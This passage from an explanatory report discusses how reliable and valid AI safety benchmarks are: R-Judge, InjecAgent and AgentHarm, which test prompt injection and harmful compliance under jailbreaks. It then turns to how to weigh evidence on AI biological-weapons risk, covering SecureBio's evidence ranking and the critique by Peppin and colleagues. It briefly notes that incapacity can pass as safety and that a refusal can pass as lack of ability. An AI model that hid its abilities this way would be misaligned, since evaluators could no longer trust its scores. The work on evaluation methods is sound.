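|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | 570 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 90% |
| InjecAgent | 300 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 88% |
| AgentHarm | 44 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 79% |

AgentHarm is only slightly larger than the hypothetical 40-task test, so a small test can rank a varied group of models consistently. But each model took each test only once, so the figures don't include variation between runs. They also leave out any error a different grader would have revealed.

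The tests nevertheless ranked the models' safety differently. The rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. When tests are this consistent, the attenuation formula implies that noise from the choice of items would shrink a correlation by only about 3%, so the tests probably measure different things, as the researchers expected.

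R-Judge's correlation with general capability depended on the scoring rule. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, was 0.71 when the score averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted safe records alone. General knowledge also had a correlation of 0.60 with models' success on a separate set of retail tasks. After adjusting for that knowledge, the researchers detected no link between the three safety tests and success on the retail tasks. With so few models, however, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

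AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on a separate test of harmful answers under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. After the same adjustment, the correlation was 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The second premise requires this kind of pattern, though Wang and colleagues note that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests and so can't show that a model is safe in general.

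The developer of a hazard test could make the same adjustment. Difficult biology requires general ability, so we should expect the test's scores to correlate somewhat with general ability. But if the secret test's scores predict nothing beyond what scores on a public exam predict, they are weak evidence of any special capability with weapons.

A consistent score can still be misleading. R-Judge's main measure combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would be perfectly consistent and would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

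AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on a difficult science exam, had the best safety score of the 18 models, perhaps partly because it couldn't complete the tasks. The opposite error occurs when a hazard test counts a refusal as a lack of ability.

### Tests among other kinds of evidence

SecureBio ranks the evidence about AI and biological weapons by how convincing it is:

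| Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | Cheap, and enough to justify further research | Won't convince sceptics |
| Tests of models | Comparable and easy to repeat on each new model | Uncertain connection to real harm |
| Uplift trials in laboratories | Measure what people achieve in practice | Slow, expensive and soon out of date |
| Actual attacks or near misses | Most conclusive, if investigators can show that AI made the difference | Come too late |

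SecureBio does not give demonstrations, such as a striking conversation with a model, their own rank as evidence. They can prove that a capability exists, but SecureBio sees them mainly as a way to communicate better evidence. It compares tests of models to laboratory experiments on a new drug, which are stronger evidence than reasoning about how the drug should work but weaker than a trial in patients.

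The case for tests is largely that they cost less than uplift trials. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large enough uplift trial costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a trial once a year, but not for every model release. SecureBio builds such tests and so has an interest in this argument, but recent release schedules support it.

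Sceptics reply that easily gathered evidence is of little use if it is about the wrong thing. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, point out that finding information and making a plan are early stages of an attack, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. At the time, they knew of no study that connected a model's help with information to success at the later stages. They called for analysis of every stage of an attack, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions.

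Part of their case is out of date. They concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, partly because trials with 45 and 100 participants had found no significant benefit over the internet alone. Models have improved greatly since then, and a trial that finds no significant benefit may still have missed one. But their argument about the chain doesn't depend on the model, and it applies to any written test.

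The disagreement is about how the stages are related. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a model that raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 60% triples the chance of the whole attack, however difficult the laboratory work is. But if the people who can do the laboratory work could already make the plan, the model barely changes that chance. A trial that follows the same people through several stages could distinguish these cases, but a written test can't.

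Physical trials are better evidence in principle, but they need reliable results as much as tests do. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues couldn't distinguish no benefit from a doubling. SecureBio adds that critics may dismiss even a well-run trial if its participants don't match the attackers they worry about. It also says that a poorly designed trial may lead people to conclude that there is no risk when the trial couldn't have detected it.

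SecureBio proposes using a few good trials to calibrate cheaper tests. Researchers would record where a model failed to help participants get past a common laboratory mistake, then check whether a test on the same laboratory method shows the same weakness. If differences between models in a trial matched differences in their test scores, developers could use the tests to estimate uplift for each new release.

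Measurement error weakens the observed correlation between test scores and trial results (attenuation), so it would take a long time to establish that the two are related. If trial results have a reliability of 0.4 and the test has a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only about 0.57. With one trial a year and one model in each, five years would yield five data points, and the confidence interval around that correlation would still include zero. Comparing several models within each trial would produce data points faster, but dividing the participants among more groups would make each result noisier.
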